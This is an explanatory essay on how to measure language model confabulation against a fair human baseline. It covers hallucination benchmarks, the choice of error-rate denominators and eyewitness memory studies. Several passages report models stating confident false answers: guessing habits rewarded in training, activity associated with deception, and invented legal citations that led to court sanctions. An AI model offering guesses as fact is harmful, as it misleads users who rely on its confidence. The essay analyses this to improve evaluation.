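# Building a fair human baseline for judging language model confabulation rates

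## The claim that models make things up less often than people

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false things as fact, such as invented court cases or dissertation titles. Most people in AI call this hallucination. People do something similar. Witnesses remember details that were not at the scene, survey respondents give opinions on laws that do not exist, and some patients with brain damage describe events that never happened. Finding out whether models do this more or less often than people requires testing both on comparable terms, which very few people have done.

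Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, made the best-known version of this claim on 22 May 2025. At a press briefing during Code with Claude, the company's first developer event, he said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". He added that it depended on how one measured it. Zeff (2025) reported the remark for the news site TechCrunch in *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans*, and other outlets took the quotation from there.

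Amodei was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with human-level intelligence or beyond. According to Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, he did not think hallucination would necessarily prevent AGI. Madhyamam's *AI hallucinates less than humans despite persistent challenges* adds his argument that occasional mistakes by a model should not count against its intelligence, because people in politics, the media and other professions commonly get things wrong. He granted that false statements made with confidence are a problem. He was much more tentative than the headlines, offering a suspicion, with a caveat about measurement, to support a point about intelligence.

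*Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (Business Today, 2025) reports that Amodei also spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, and cited internal tests in which models like Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes. Such tests could support the claim, but the article is dated 26 May 2025, before the fair had opened. Its organisers had announced it for 11 to 14 June (VivaTech, 2025). Perhaps the writer confused two occasions. The article also gives no questions, number of participants or link, and Anthropic appears never to have published such results, so the quizzes can't be counted as evidence until it does.

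Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans*, citing TechCrunch, notes that the claim is hard to confirm because most hallucination benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) compare models with one another rather than with people. This is still largely true. A current example is AA-Omniscience, a set of about 6,000 difficult factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4.2%, in the November 2026 update among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That helps a buyer choose between models but doesn't show whether 4.2% is better than a person would do. A person would also be hard to place on the scale. Under the scoring rule that Artificial Analysis (2025) published, which counts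 wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, someone who replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero. The 45% condition presumably exists to exclude models that behave like that.

Developers' own tests raise the same difficulty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic model card (the document that accompanies a model's release), describes 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions written by people. Graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the score is correct answers minus incorrect ones. A published human score on that set would give Amodei's claim some support.

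One exception is TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that has a human result. People answered 94% of its 817 questions correctly, and the best model of the time answered 58%. Copper Sun's *AI hallucination is structural* (2026) repeats these figures. Taken at face value, they count against Amodei's claim, but they describe models that have long since been replaced, and the questions are built around popular misconceptions, which is a narrower matter than making things up.

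Before Amodei spoke, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, had made a different objection that also applies to Amodei's claim. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus writes that people say untrue things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or have mental disorders. He argues that a model's errors come from a different process, which reconstructs likely words and produces true and false statements in the same way, so human error neither excuses nor fixes the model's limitations. Part of his case is out of date. He wrote that models cannot check their own work, but testers now have to switch off web search and other tools to see what a model can answer from memory. His logical point still holds. Even good proof that people make things up more often than models would not settle whether a model's rate is low enough for a given use.

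### What the words mean

Confabulation is false content offered as true with no intent to deceive, and the word can apply to both people and models. In AI, a model's confabulation is usually called hallucination, although *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) criticizes how inconsistently writers use that term. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods stated with too much confidence. In one of its examples, three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three answered, but none gave the right title or year.

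A false memory is a person's recollection of something that did not happen or that nobody presented to them. It is one source of confabulation, though a person can have a false memory for years and never mention it. Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". A human baseline is a measured human result on a task, used for comparison with a model's result. Amodei offered an impression of how often people make things up, not a measurement.

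Many writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, such as a voice, and a model that invents a citation has not misperceived anything. Neurologists use "confabulation" when patients with brain damage make statements that do not fit their history or present situation. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) repeats an old description of it as "honest lying", because the patient believes what he says. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness and makes it clearer that there is no malice.

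Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, makes a bolder case for the word "confabulation" by arguing that people and models do the same thing. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future* summarises his view that the brain builds a memory from connections that changed at the time of the event, influenced by everything learned since, rather than retrieving a stored file. He thinks a language model builds its answers in much the same way. His example is John Dean, the former White House counsel, who testified about Watergate under oath without knowing that tapes existed. Hinton says Dean described meetings that never took place, with details that were plausible given what he knew. On this account, there is no sharp boundary between remembering something and making it up.

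Writers disagree about how closely model confabulation resembles the human kind. *Confabulation* concedes that both "hallucination" and "confabulation" are analogies from psychiatry that treat a program as if it were a patient, and that medical writers have weighed the stigma of one against the unwanted associations of the other without finding a better definition. Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, disputes the comparison itself, arguing that models make things up wholesale and humans rarely do. ChatGPT once claimed that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspects it had scrambled the name of Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He says he has never met a person who made up anything so outlandish, except as a joke.

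Neither Marcus nor Hinton gives a confabulation rate. Marcus argues from the people he knows, but the people who confabulate most freely are patients in neurological wards, whom few people meet. Hinton's use of the word also has a weakness. In the talk that Marcus was answering, Hinton called Marcus himself a case of confabulation for having a mistaken idea of how neural networks store text. If holding a wrong theory counts, the word covers nearly every error anyone makes, which leaves little distinct to measure.

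### Lies, slips and borrowed mistakes

Confabulation excludes lying, which is saying something you believe is false because you want somebody else to believe it. With people, the distinction is clear enough in principle. Dean confabulated if he believed his testimony and lied if he did not. The distinction is less clear with models. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, argues that a model's false answers are guesses. Training rewards a lucky guess and does not punish an unlucky one, so a model learns always to guess, and later training only partly removes the habit. Schoolchildren also guess on multiple-choice tests, but hardly any of them would invent an essay on the cotton gin, complete with a made-up historian, because a tiny chance of a better mark is not worth the embarrassment.

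The essay's author first meant to call these answers lies, because researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates find activity associated with deception. The author gave way after friends objected that the model has no better answer to hold back. The objection seems right, but an unlikely guess stated as fact still conveys more confidence than is justified, which is uncomfortably close to deceiving. Someone running a comparison is unlikely to determine what a model intends, but they can avoid giving either people or models a reason to deceive.

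Ordinary error is harder to exclude, because a plain mistake is also false content offered in good faith. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* gives an example of hallucination in which ChatGPT, asked for twice the derivative of 3x², replied 12 instead of 12x. Nobody would think a student who dropped the x had made something up. Confabulation differs from ordinary error in that the respondent supplies content, such as a name, date or incident, without any source for it.

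People also give wrong answers when they know the right one. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls the equivalent in models "semantic illusion" and reserves "confabulation" for cases where the knowledge is missing. It counts an error as confabulation if the answer stays wrong no matter how one runs the trained model. If some change in how the model is run brings out the right answer, the model had the knowledge. This test is sensible, but it has no exact human counterpart, because nobody can ask the same person the same question fifty times and get fifty independent answers.

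Persistence also fails to separate invention from the repetition of a common misconception. Someone who says that we use only a tenth of our brains is repeating something they heard, not making it up. Models train on text that contains errors and half-truths, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, and a falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly will persist through any rewording. TruthfulQA mostly catches repeated mistakes of this kind. Questions about things that don't exist are better at catching invention, because there is usually no popular error to repeat.

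### What the human figure is for

A human baseline can help decide whether a model should replace a person in a job, how far to trust an answer, or whether models and people make errors in the same way. People often conflate these questions, but a baseline that suits one may be useless for another.

A law firm considering whether to have a model draft its citations should test the model against the lawyers who draft them now, with their usual databases, deadlines and a colleague who checks the result. The model should have the tools and checking that the firm would really give it. News reports cannot replace such a test. Anthropic's own lawyers had to apologise in 2025 after Claude put an incorrect citation into a court filing. By June 2026, Voss reports, a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, and sanctions in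 one case came to more than $110,000. These cases show real harm, but they do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI in that time, and the tracker does not count false citations that lawyers produced unaided. Marcus's objection is much weaker here, because the lawyer's error rate matters a great deal to a firm choosing between a lawyer and a model, whatever causes the errors.

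A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often answers of that kind, given with that much confidence, are true. The useful human comparison is with whoever the user would otherwise have asked. For the dose of a medicine, that is a pharmacist, not the average person. The comparison should also record when the pharmacist hesitates or offers to look it up, since people rely on such signals. Amodei's remark that models make things up in "more surprising ways" deserves more attention here than it got. People have a lifetime's practice in judging where other people are unreliable, but a model that is wrong less often could mislead its users more if its errors occur where nobody thinks to check.

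Hinton and Marcus disagree about whether people and models make mistakes in the same way, and an overall error rate is hardly relevant to that question. A person and a model might each get a tenth of the questions wrong, but miss different questions for unrelated reasons. Even the same pattern of behaviour, as Marcus says, can come from many different mechanisms. A researcher would want to test ordinary people, and perhaps patients who confabulate, on the same material as the model, without databases or colleagues to catch their mistakes. The researcher could then compare patterns of error, such as whether the Moses question misleads both and whether a change in wording that makes people invent more has the same effect on the model. Amodei's argument about AGI relies on a similar comparison, between human mistakes that we forgive and machine mistakes that he thinks we should forgive, so even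 a properly measured lower rate would do little to settle it.

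## What counts as a confabulation, and what to divide by

To calculate a confabulation rate, an evaluator has to classify every response, count the false ones and choose a denominator. Each of these steps can determine whether the person or the model looks better, and current benchmarks differ in how they do them.

### Sorting the responses

An answerable question has three basic outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. An unanswerable question, such as one about an animal that doesn't exist, can only get a false answer or an abstention. Replying that there is no such animal counts as an abstention, although it is a better reply than "I don't know".

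Answers that are true but vague don't fit any of these categories well. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth category for them, "partially correct". When the question was the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 was right, 25 was partially correct and 28.0 was wrong. Human respondents will often need this category, because people who are unsure tend to give a rougher answer. Someone who places a birthday "sometime in autumn", for example, may well be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that bluffs, by contrast, are often specific, such as "September 30".

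Hedged answers are harder to classify. Suppose someone replies, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912", and the year is wrong. Jackson and colleagues would count this as an error, because under their rules a response is an abstention only if it contains no answer at all. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026, groups low-confidence answers with "I don't know". If a person hedges half of their wrong answers, switching from the first rule to the second halves their error rate. The October paper also includes a survey of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination. All but one said confident errors should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. An evaluator would do best to count hedged errors separately for both people and models, since a listener treats "maybe 1912" differently from "1912".

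Even careful sorting produces a count of wrong answers, which only approximates a count of confabulations, because some wrong answers are slips or popular misconceptions and some made-up answers happen to be right. A person who has no idea whether two countries signed a treaty in 1912 or 1913, and picks one, has made up the answer either way, but the evaluator will notice only half the time. Unanswerable questions, such as a request to describe a nonexistent animal, avoid the problem of lucky guesses because no made-up answer can be right.

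### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a person and a model take the same test of 100 answerable questions. The person gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. The model gets 70 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 15. There are three common ways to calculate an error rate from the numbers of right answers (R), wrong answers (W) and abstentions (A).

| Rate | Formula | Person | Model |
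|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per question | W / (R + W + A) | 10 / 100 = 10% | 15 / 100 = 15% |
| Error rate per attempt | W / (R + W) | 10 / 50 = 20% | 15 / 85 = 17.6% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | W / (W + A) | 10 / 60 = 16.7% | 15 / 30 = 50% |

The person makes things up less often per question and far less often as a share of non-correct responses, but the model does so less often per attempt. Amodei's caveat that the result depends on how one measures it was therefore true of this test.

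The rates suit different purposes. A law firm that will put the same hundred queries to either a lawyer or a model needs the rate per question to estimate how many false statements it will have to catch. A user who already has an answer needs the rate per attempt, because the questions the respondent did not answer no longer matter. The share of non-correct responses that are confabulations measures what a respondent does when it lacks the answer, and it comes closest to what most people mean by a tendency to make things up.

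The first rate, errors per question, equals the fraction of questions a respondent doesn't get right multiplied by the last rate, the fraction of those that it answers falsely. For the person this is 60% times 16.7%, or 10%. For the model it is 30% times 50%, or 15%. When it doesn't have the answer, the model is three times as likely as the person to answer falsely, but it lacks the answer half as often. If the model still got 70 questions right, it would match the person's rate with 10 wrong answers when the evaluator divides by questions, 17.5 when dividing by attempts, and 5 when dividing by non-correct responses.

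That last threshold looks harsh, and the measure can get worse when a model learns more. Suppose an earlier version of the model got 60 questions right and 15 wrong and abstained on 25, and its developer then taught it the answers to ten of the questions it had abstained on. Wrong answers would rise from 37.5% to 50% of its non-correct responses, although it would make no more false statements than before. The measure also compares behaviour on different questions. The 30 that the model missed are probably the hardest in the set, while the person's 60 include many easier ones, and respondents may guess more or less often on hard questions than on easy ones. Comparing only the questions that both missed would be fairer but would discard most of the data.

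Respondents can lower any of these rates by declining to answer, so each rate needs the proportion of right answers beside it. Better still, an evaluator can publish R, W and A, which lets readers calculate all three rates.

Unanswerable questions need a separate rate, which is the number of false answers to them divided by the number asked. Someone who is asked about 20 nonexistent animals and invents details about 8 of them has a rate of 40%. Combining these questions with answerable ones would make the overall rate depend on how many of each the evaluator happened to include.

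For long text, the usual unit is the claim, and the rate is the number of false or unsupported claims divided by the number checked. A longer text can have a lower rate but contain more false claims. A model that writes an essay with 40 claims and gets 4 wrong has a rate of 10%, while a person who writes 5 claims and gets 1 wrong has a rate of 20%. A writer can also lower the rate by adding safe, obvious statements.

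### What the current benchmarks report

AA-Omniscience, the test behind the 4.2% figure in Voss's headline, divides wrong answers by all non-correct responses, including partially correct ones. The closed-book test covers 42 topics across fields such as law, health, business and software. Models first read an instruction to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. The benchmark's main score is right answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. In the worked example, the person would score 30 and the model 55. Jackson and colleagues concede that on this scale a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

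On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of AA-Omniscience, without the questions that were already public or had become too easy for models. Artificial Analysis says the new set has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. In early November, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. But Voss's report gave the 4.2% rate to Carbon, so Voss may have confused the two models.

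Carbon has the best main score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its main score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or about two thirds of those it didn't get right. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and a little under 5% wrong, so Fable gave roughly five times as many wrong answers. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 24% of Fable's attempts were wrong, against 7% of Carbon's. Carbon is lower on all three error rates, but they don't show that Fable answered more questions correctly.

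Readers easily misunderstand this benchmark's hallucination rate. On the board for the earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate of all, 1%. The model must have declined or half-answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the benchmark over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Its score still went up because the extra right answers outnumbered the extra wrong ones. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as a share of total answers, yet gives one model an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These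 can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The model's wrong answers came to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the rate per attempt for its short factual questions. A program writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each run, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, so that models can't have memorised the test. The results show the same reversal as the worked example. GPT-4o answered nearly everything, and 45% of its answers were wrong. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the questions and got 51% of its attempts wrong. GPT-4o therefore did better per attempt, but its rate per question works out at 43%, compared with 19% for Haiku.

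HalluLens also has the clearest test of pure invention. Bang and colleagues asked models to describe things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a printer from the "JetPrintIMIO" brand, and counted how often each model described them as if they were real. The rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for a small Mistral model, with GPT-4o at 42%. General caution explains only part of the spread. Llama 3.1 405B also declined more than half of the real questions, but Claude 3 Haiku declined even more of them and still described 40% of the invented things. All 13 models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test would be easy to give to people, since they wouldn't know the invented names either.

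Another part of HalluLens asks for long answers, and about 71% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were supported. To avoid rewarding very short answers, Bang and colleagues also score the number of supported facts, up to a target of 32. A comparison of human and model essays would need a similar correction, since models will usually write more.

SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision by Google researchers of OpenAI's SimpleQA, asks for short facts from memory. Its main measure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The person in the worked example would score 53 and the model 76. F1 rewards knowledge and discourages wild guessing, but you can't calculate an error rate from it alone. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, note that GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% on the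 original SimpleQA, close to the maximum possible, since about 3% of the questions are faulty. Because the model could look up answers, that score shouldn't be compared with that of a person answering from memory.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because tests like this had become too easy. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judging program then splits the answers into claims, looks up the sources, reading the full text when necessary, and calculates the confabulation rate per claim. For coding, it judges each response as a whole. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since replaced, had rates of about 30%, the lowest in the paper. Without search, Opus 4.5's rate was about 60%.

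These rates are much higher than the 4% on AA-Omniscience, but they count something different. A claim fails if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it, so a true statement with a bad reference counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when they are meant to have answers that don't change over time. Scholars also misdescribe papers. To get a comparable human rate, somebody would have to ask people to write cited answers to the same questions and run their claims through the same judge.

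Summary-faithfulness tests don't depend on what a model already knows. The software company Vectara runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind. Models summarise documents, and the rate is the share of summaries that contain anything the document doesn't support. A single unsupported detail is enough for a summary to count, so longer summaries are at greater risk. The leaderboard can lag well behind new model releases. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* uses the leaderboard's May 2026 snapshot and lists many models without results on Vectara's newer set of documents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A low rate shows that a model sticks to a text it has been given, but not how it behaves without one. The human equivalent is a person summarising an article with the article open, but Vectara ranks only models.

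All of these tests use questions or documents chosen for the purpose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses 400 real conversations, each with two questions and two replies. Annotators labelled every reply and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%). The rate again depends on the denominator, here replies or conversations. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so both rates are for a much earlier generation of models.

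Ren and colleagues also use the word broadly. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes the drug in general terms. The annotators called this a hallucination because the reply didn't match the request. In another, the model gets the algebra wrong in a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Only 157 of the 251 flagged replies, or 19.6% of all replies, conflicted with facts about the world, and some of those were faulty reasoning too. The sample also doesn't quite represent everyday use, because Ren and colleagues left out stories, computer code, unsafe requests and every conversation that didn't have exactly two exchanges. An evaluator could still make a similar count for humans by collecting real questions that people put to librarians, pharmacists or colleagues and labelling the replies by the same rules. Unlike a quiz, this would show how often people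 mislead each other in ordinary life.

### Annotators are not respondents

None of these six tests appears to have a human score. People took part in several of them, but as authors, reviewers or judges. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and tested them on models to check they were hard enough, but they report no experts taking the test. Keeping the questions that models find hard also biases any later comparison in favour of people. Domain experts reviewed the HalluHard questions, and Ren's annotators read replies that models had written to other people.

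Some of these papers report a percentage for humans, but it isn't a baseline for confabulation. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten model answers, and the students agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. These figures don't show that people are wrong about 7% of the time and models 30%, because they measure only how often the students agreed, and two people can agree and both be wrong. The students also had the papers in front of them and spent around ten hours deciding whether somebody else's statements matched a source, which is much easier than producing the statements from memory. Two annotators could agree on every item of an answer key and be unable to answer a single question without looking it up.

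The more annotators agree, the more an answer key can be trusted, and the smaller the differences a test can measure. Ren and colleagues' three annotators reached a kappa of 0.591, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement, which suggests that hallucinations were hard to tell from acceptable replies. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their machine-written answer key and found 2.8% of it wrong. A respondent who knew everything would appear to make errors on nearly 3% of the questions. If a person and a model both had very low error rates, mistakes in the key alone could produce a difference of a percentage point or two between them.

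A real human baseline requires people to take the test. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has one. Artificial Analysis reports that people with doctorates scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. These accuracy figures don't separate people who guessed wrongly from people who would have said "I don't know" if the test had let them, so they can't be used to calculate a confabulation rate.

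TruthfulQA came closer in 2021. Its graders counted a reply such as "no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The human score of 94% therefore amounts to an error rate of about 6% per question, against 42% for the best model of the time. But Bang and colleagues argue that the test measures factuality, not hallucination. They define hallucination by comparing a model's output with its training data, so a model that repeats a myth from that data isn't hallucinating. This definition can't be applied to people in practice, because nobody has a record of everything a person has read and heard.

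### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives a procedure for distinguishing semantic illusions, where the model has the right answer but fails to produce it, from confabulations, where it lacks the knowledge. The tester rephrases a question the model got wrong, without adding hints, and asks it again under several instructions and levels of sampling randomness. If the model answers correctly even once, the error is a semantic illusion. If it is never right but admits uncertainty at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty. If it is wrong and confident every time, the error is a confabulation.

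This use of the word is narrower than usual. A semantic illusion is also false content offered in good faith, and it misleads anyone who relies on it. A comparison between people and models should therefore count both kinds of error in its main rate and use the distinction between them to explain the result.

Wrong answers can come from missing knowledge even if they change each time the model is asked. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month came first), 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The paper also gives a way to estimate how much knowledge will be missing. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, because birthdays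 follow no pattern from which it could work them out.

The October paper tested its labels on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with 30 rewordings of each trivia question. About ten rewordings were enough for stable labels. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations in the narrow sense and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%, but confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So in most cases where the models seemed to lack the knowledge, they could indicate this when invited to.

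The fall to 4% makes the models look somewhat better than they are. A single "I don't know" in response to any version of a question removes that question from the confabulation group, even if the model answered the original wording falsely and with full confidence, which is all a user who asked once would have seen.

The semantic illusion label is also applied loosely. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, about what someone would get by guessing among six plausible candidates. Some of these "illusions" are probably lucky guesses, especially where a question has few possible answers. A stricter rule would require the right answer more often than chance would produce it. Still, the distinction seems to reflect a real difference. Correction methods that rely on a model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions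 they detected and only 4% of the confabulations, which would be hard to explain if the labels reflected only luck.

The Moses question, which the paper offers as the human parallel, isn't a perfect match, because the person overlooks a false premise but can recall the story of the ark. A closer equivalent is when someone fails to recall something they know and would get right on another attempt, such as forgetting a name during a quiz and remembering it on the way home, or blurting out the wrong name and correcting it a minute later.

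A tester could look for such knowledge by rewording the missed questions and asking them again a week later, though some people will have looked up the answers by then. The tester could also show people several possible answers after the test and see whether they pick the right one. These options are a hint, which the October procedure forbids, so the model should get the same options. A third method is to give different wordings to different people. That would show whether a wording trips people up in general, but not whether a particular person knew the answer.

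Whatever the method, the model and the people it is compared with need the same number of attempts at each question. Further attempts can only move an error from missing knowledge to unused knowledge, so the count of missing knowledge is always an upper limit, and it shrinks as the tester keeps asking. If the model gets thirty attempts at each question and a person gets two, the model will seem to know a great deal that it fails to use, while the person will seem not to know.

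## Human rates from eyewitness and false-memory research

Psychologists have counted people's false statements for decades, mostly to help police and courts judge witnesses. Their experiments have human respondents, unlike the model benchmarks, but the published rates range from about 5% to 70%. Most of that spread comes from differences in procedure and in what the researchers counted, which could be false details, false answers or people who came to believe in something that never happened. A statement such as "30% of people form false memories" can't be compared with a model's hallucination rate without knowing what the 30% is a share of.

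### Free recall and coded interviews

People make few errors when they describe an event in their own words without being asked about particular details. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, had younger and older adults experience real events that the researchers controlled and could check, then asked for free recall days to years later. Participants forgot a great deal, and those who were older or had waited longer gave fewer details. But 93% to 95% of the details participants gave were accurate, regardless of age or delay. Memory scientists and other academics surveyed for the same paper had expected much lower accuracy.

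An error rate of 5% to 7% per detail is low partly because the speaker chooses what to mention. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a door leaves it out, and nobody records an abstention. Details that no one can check, such as what the person was thinking, aren't counted either. A comparable test for a model would give it a recording or long document about a single event, ask it to describe the event, and divide the number of false claims by the number of checkable claims. HalluLens's long-answer test uses the same unit, but it asks for general knowledge rather than an account of something the respondent has just seen or read.

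Researchers who study police interviewing also count details, and some count confabulations separately from other errors. Coders compare a transcript with the film that the witness saw. A witness who says the robber's green jacket was blue has given an incorrect detail, while one who mentions a gun when there was none has confabulated. *The Cognitive Interview* (Köhnken, Milne and colleagues, 1999) combined 42 studies of an interviewing technique that encourages witnesses to search their memories thoroughly. On average, 85% of the details in those interviews were correct, compared with 82% in ordinary interviews. The remaining 15% and 18% include both incorrect details and confabulations.

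The coders' definition of "confabulation" is too narrow for a comparison with models, since a witness who confidently describes a green jacket as blue has also presented false content as true. As with semantic illusions in models, the main rate should include both altered and invented details. Researchers who study automatic summaries make much the same distinction, between statements that contradict a document and statements with no basis in it, so the two categories can be applied to models quite easily. Interview studies often report confabulations as an average number per interview, which has to be divided by the total number of details before it can be compared with other rates.

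### Questions about things the witness never saw

An interviewer who wasn't at the scene can't know which questions a witness can answer. For example, a police officer may ask about the logo on a robber's shirt when the shirt was plain. Psychologists reproduce this situation by showing people a film and then asking about plausible details that weren't in it. This is the closest human equivalent of asking a model about animals and printers that don't exist.

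Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) give usable rates in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*. They showed 54 students a five-minute video of a burglary and police chase. The students freely recalled what they had seen, then did word puzzles for 25 minutes. An interviewer told them they could say they didn't know, and asked 20 questions aloud. Ten could be answered from the video, such as what was written on the back of the robber's vest, and ten could not, such as where the robbers said they were going afterwards.

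Before the questions, half the students had two to four minutes of training in asking themselves whether they had the information, where it came from and how certain they were of it. A second experiment, with 50 other students, replaced the training with a one-sentence warning that some questions might not have an answer. The results for the unanswerable questions were as follows.

| Group | Said the detail wasn't there | Said "don't know" | Gave a false answer |
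|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no training | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Experiment 1, trained | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Experiment 2, warned | 43% | 27% | 30% |

Without training or a warning, students gave false answers to about three in ten of these questions, even though the interviewer had told them they didn't have to answer. The two experiments had similar results, which is encouraging, but the groups were small. With about 27 people in the untrained group, the margin of error is around seven percentage points either way. Students' rates also varied a good deal, and ten questions about one video cover only a narrow range of what a witness might be asked.

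Training reduced false answers by a third, and the students said instead that the detail wasn't there. The warning hardly changed the number of false answers. Warned students said "don't know" more often but were less inclined to reject a question outright. This matters for testing models because testers usually warn a model about unanswerable questions in a single sentence at the top of the prompt. In *It was not mentioned*, Skopicz-Radkiewicz, Derda and Niedźwieńska (2023) found that a small change to the response format worked about as well as training. The change kept people aware throughout that a question might be unanswerable and that they should reject it if so. A reminder beside every question may therefore work better than one warning at the start, at least for people.

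Untrained students in the first experiment got 46% of the answerable questions right and 33% wrong, and said "don't know" to 21%, so about 41% of their attempted answers were wrong. When they didn't give the right answer, they gave a false one 60% of the time, twice as often as when they were asked about something that wasn't in the video. This is probably because people can build on a partial memory, such as a half-remembered vest. Unanswerable questions are the cleanest way to detect invention, but they may understate how often people invent details about things they partly remember.

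#### What "don't know" means

A witness who says "don't know" may mean that they have forgotten, or that there was nothing to remember. Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2008), in *"Don't know" responding to answerable and unanswerable questions*, asked people which they meant. Participants had watched a video and answered both answerable and unanswerable questions about it, some with misleading wording and some under hypnosis. One third of the "don't know" replies meant that the information had not been in the video. People said "don't know" less often, and responded less accurately, when a question was unanswerable or misleading.

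Once the researchers recoded the replies by meaning, accuracy on the answerable questions fell, and it fell further for hypnotised participants. This happened because "don't know" can mean "there was no writing", which is false if the robber's vest in the video had writing on it, although a scorer would normally count the reply as an abstention. On an unanswerable question, the same reply is the best one available. Fisico (2009), in *The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation*, also found that asking people to clarify raised their accuracy on unanswerable questions and lowered it on answerable ones. A tester can easily ask a model the same follow-up question.

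#### Encouraging and discouraging it

Scoboria and Fisico (2013), in *Encouraging and clarifying "don't know" responses enhances interview quality*, used the burglary video to test the effect of instructions about saying "don't know". They encouraged one group of students to say it whenever they were unsure, asked another to avoid it unless absolutely necessary, and gave the rest no instruction about it. According to *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events* (2024), the encouraged students said "don't know" more often, to both kinds of question, and made fewer errors overall than either of the other groups.

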